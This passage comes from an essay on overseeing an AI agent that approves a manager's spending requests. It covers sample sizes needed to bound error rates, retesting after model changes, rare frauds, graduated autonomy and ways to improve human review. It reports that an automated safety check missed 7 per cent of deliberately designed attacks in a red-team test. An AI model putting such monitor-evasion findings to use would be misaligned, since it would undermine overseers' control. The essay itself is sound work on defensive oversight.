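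A company could test directly how much seeing the twin's decision influences the manager's. She would decide half of a random set of requests before seeing her twin's decision, and the other half afterwards. If she agreed with the twin on 80 per cent of the first half and 95 per cent of the second, then about 15 percentage points of the agreement would come from seeing its answer. None of the twin trials described above made this comparison.

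### How many checks a claim of accuracy needs

Suppose the company picks n of the twin's decisions at random and the manager finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the twin's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. When n is large, it is approximately:

upper limit on the error rate = 3 ÷ n

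The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The formula assumes that the manager catches every error in the sample. If she catches only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes:

upper limit on the error rate = 3 ÷ (d × n)

The last column below uses the 13.6 per cent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, as an example of poor review.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 40 requests a week | Clean checks needed if she catches 13.6% of errors |
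|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 7.5 weeks | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 17 months | 22,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 144 years | 2.2 million |

A single manager could therefore show that her twin errs on fewer than one request in 100, or with great patience one in 1,000, but not one in 100,000. If review is poor, showing even the one-in-1,000 rate would take more than ten years.

To pass such a test reliably, a twin needs a true error rate far below the limit being tested. A twin that errs on one request in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error. For a 90 per cent chance, its true error rate would have to be about one in 28,000. The company could allow one error in the sample, but it would then need about 4,700 checks to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

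The company also needs to define an error as more than a disagreement with the manager. She contradicts herself on borderline requests, so even a twin with exactly her odds of making each decision would soon disagree with her. It makes more sense to count only the decisions she would still call mistakes after thinking about them.

### When the count restarts

The 3,000 clean checks describe one twin in one set of circumstances. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that any test result for an agent applies to a whole configured system: the model, the software around it (including its instructions, memory and permissions), the environment it works in, and the person or institution that gives it authority. Changing any of these can change the error rate.

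Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Its first attempt, at Anthropic's offices, lost money. A later version there, with improved models and oversight tools, did substantially better. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Its performance with one group of customers was a poor guide to how it would cope with another.

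The manager must restart her count of checked decisions whenever the model is replaced, which limits how low an error rate she can demonstrate. If the supplier replaces the twin's underlying language model every six months, the twin makes about 1,040 decisions between replacements. Even if she checked all of them perfectly and found no errors, she could claim only that the error rate was below about 0.3 per cent.

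After a change of model, the company doesn't always have to start from nothing. It can run 1,000 old requests through both versions and have the manager read only those on which they differ. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't reveal errors that both versions make. It also doesn't help if the manager has changed her mind, because the old rulings no longer reflect her views, or if suppliers have invented a new kind of fraud, because the old requests don't include it.

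Reviewers also need to count errors separately for each kind of request. If contracts make up 1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 30, the twin could still be wrong about nearly 10 per cent of contracts. The overall figure of 0.1 per cent is a poor basis for letting the twin sign contracts, because it comes mostly from requests such as taxi receipts.

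### Rare, costly cases

A few missed frauds can cost more than many small mistakes, and a random sample of decisions may not include any of the frauds. Suppose one request in 5,000 is a forged invoice, and a twin pays every forged invoice but handles all other requests correctly. Its error rate is only 0.02 per cent, and a random sample of 3,000 decisions has a 55 per cent chance of containing no forged invoices.

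Irreversible actions are similarly scarce in random samples. In Anthropic's data from its customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A sample of 1,000 actions would contain about eight. (A Claude model made these classifications, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be quite different for spending decisions.)

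The company can instead choose its sample deliberately, for example by checking every large invoice from a new supplier but only one taxi receipt in 50. It could also plant forged invoices to see whether the twin pays them. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewing agent in a similar way because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous cases to test it properly. If the twin refused all 300 forged invoices in such a test, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the twin would pay fewer than 1 per cent of forgeries of that kind, but a criminal might use a kind that nobody at the company had thought to plant.

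### Rules for reducing review

Many AI developers and some governments favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts under close supervision and gets more freedom as its record improves. The manager might approve every decision for the first month, then only those above $500, then only a sample. Under Singapore's guidance on AI agents, organisations should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance lists four reasons for requiring it: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user.

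A twin's good record is the most natural reason to reduce review, but it provides the least evidence about the decisions that matter most, because those are rare. The record can also mislead if the manager approved decisions without reading them. Before relying on the record, a company should plant some wrong decisions and measure how many the manager catches.

Reversibility is often easier to judge than accuracy. The company can recover an overpayment to a regular supplier by deducting it from the next invoice, so the twin can make such payments before it has a long track record. But a reversible mistake stands until someone notices it. An engineer who misses a conference because of a mistaken refusal can't attend it later, even if the manager apologises and reimburses his fee.

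Rules based on stakes direct the manager's attention to the decisions where an error would cost most. If the rule is a simple $1,000 limit, a supplier can easily evade it by splitting a $5,000 invoice into six smaller ones. The right limit also depends on how good the review is. Suppose checking a decision costs $5 of the manager's time. If the twin has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a $400 monitor, perfect review would save $20 on average, but a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors would save only $2.72, less than the cost of checking. For a $10,000 invoice with a 1 per cent chance of error, the same weak review would save $13.60 on average, so it would still be worthwhile.

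Zhu and Cai propose a stricter rule, which they call justified delegation. A company should let an agent do more only where evidence shows that its information and actions can be traced, its authority has clear limits, people or software will detect its failures, the company can recover from them, and human control suits the task. They present this as a guide to judgement rather than a certified standard. Under this rule, a year without a detected error wouldn't be enough to let the manager's twin do more unless someone had shown that errors would be detected.

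The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adds that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't have to grow with an agent's abilities. A company could limit a very capable twin to a few tasks because the manager wants to make the other decisions herself.

### Better review instead of less

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from reviewers' poor performance. They think companies have given people a nearly impossible job and should redesign it before deciding that people can't do it. Few reviewers would do well if they had to approve hundreds of technical commands while working on something else.

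Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the machine's. They could also keep their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. Companies could group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, enforce breaks, and rotate people between tasks. Nobody should review an agent if they benefit from having its work approved, which might rule out a manager whose bonus depends on how many requests her department handles.

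These ideas address known weaknesses, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work together for AI agents. The improved display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows that a sensible change may make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike systems that stop them relying on AI, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. If a company rewarded the manager for catching planted errors, she might learn to spot those errors without getting better at spotting fraud.

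Automated checks may improve faster than human review. Anthropic's check already caught far more planted commands than people did, so a company with limited money might do better to improve the check. But Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 7 per cent of deliberately designed attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. An automated reviewer also can't be held accountable to an engineer for a refusal or reconsider the manager's values for her.

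The manager could improve her review by ruling on two randomly chosen requests a week before seeing the twin's answers. If she did this for every request, the twin would save her no time. Her rulings would show how well the twin matches her when it can't influence her, keep her in practice, and give it fresh examples to learn from. About 100 such rulings a year would be enough to expose a twin that makes a clear mistake on one request in ten, but far too few to show that its rate of clear mistakes is below one in 100.
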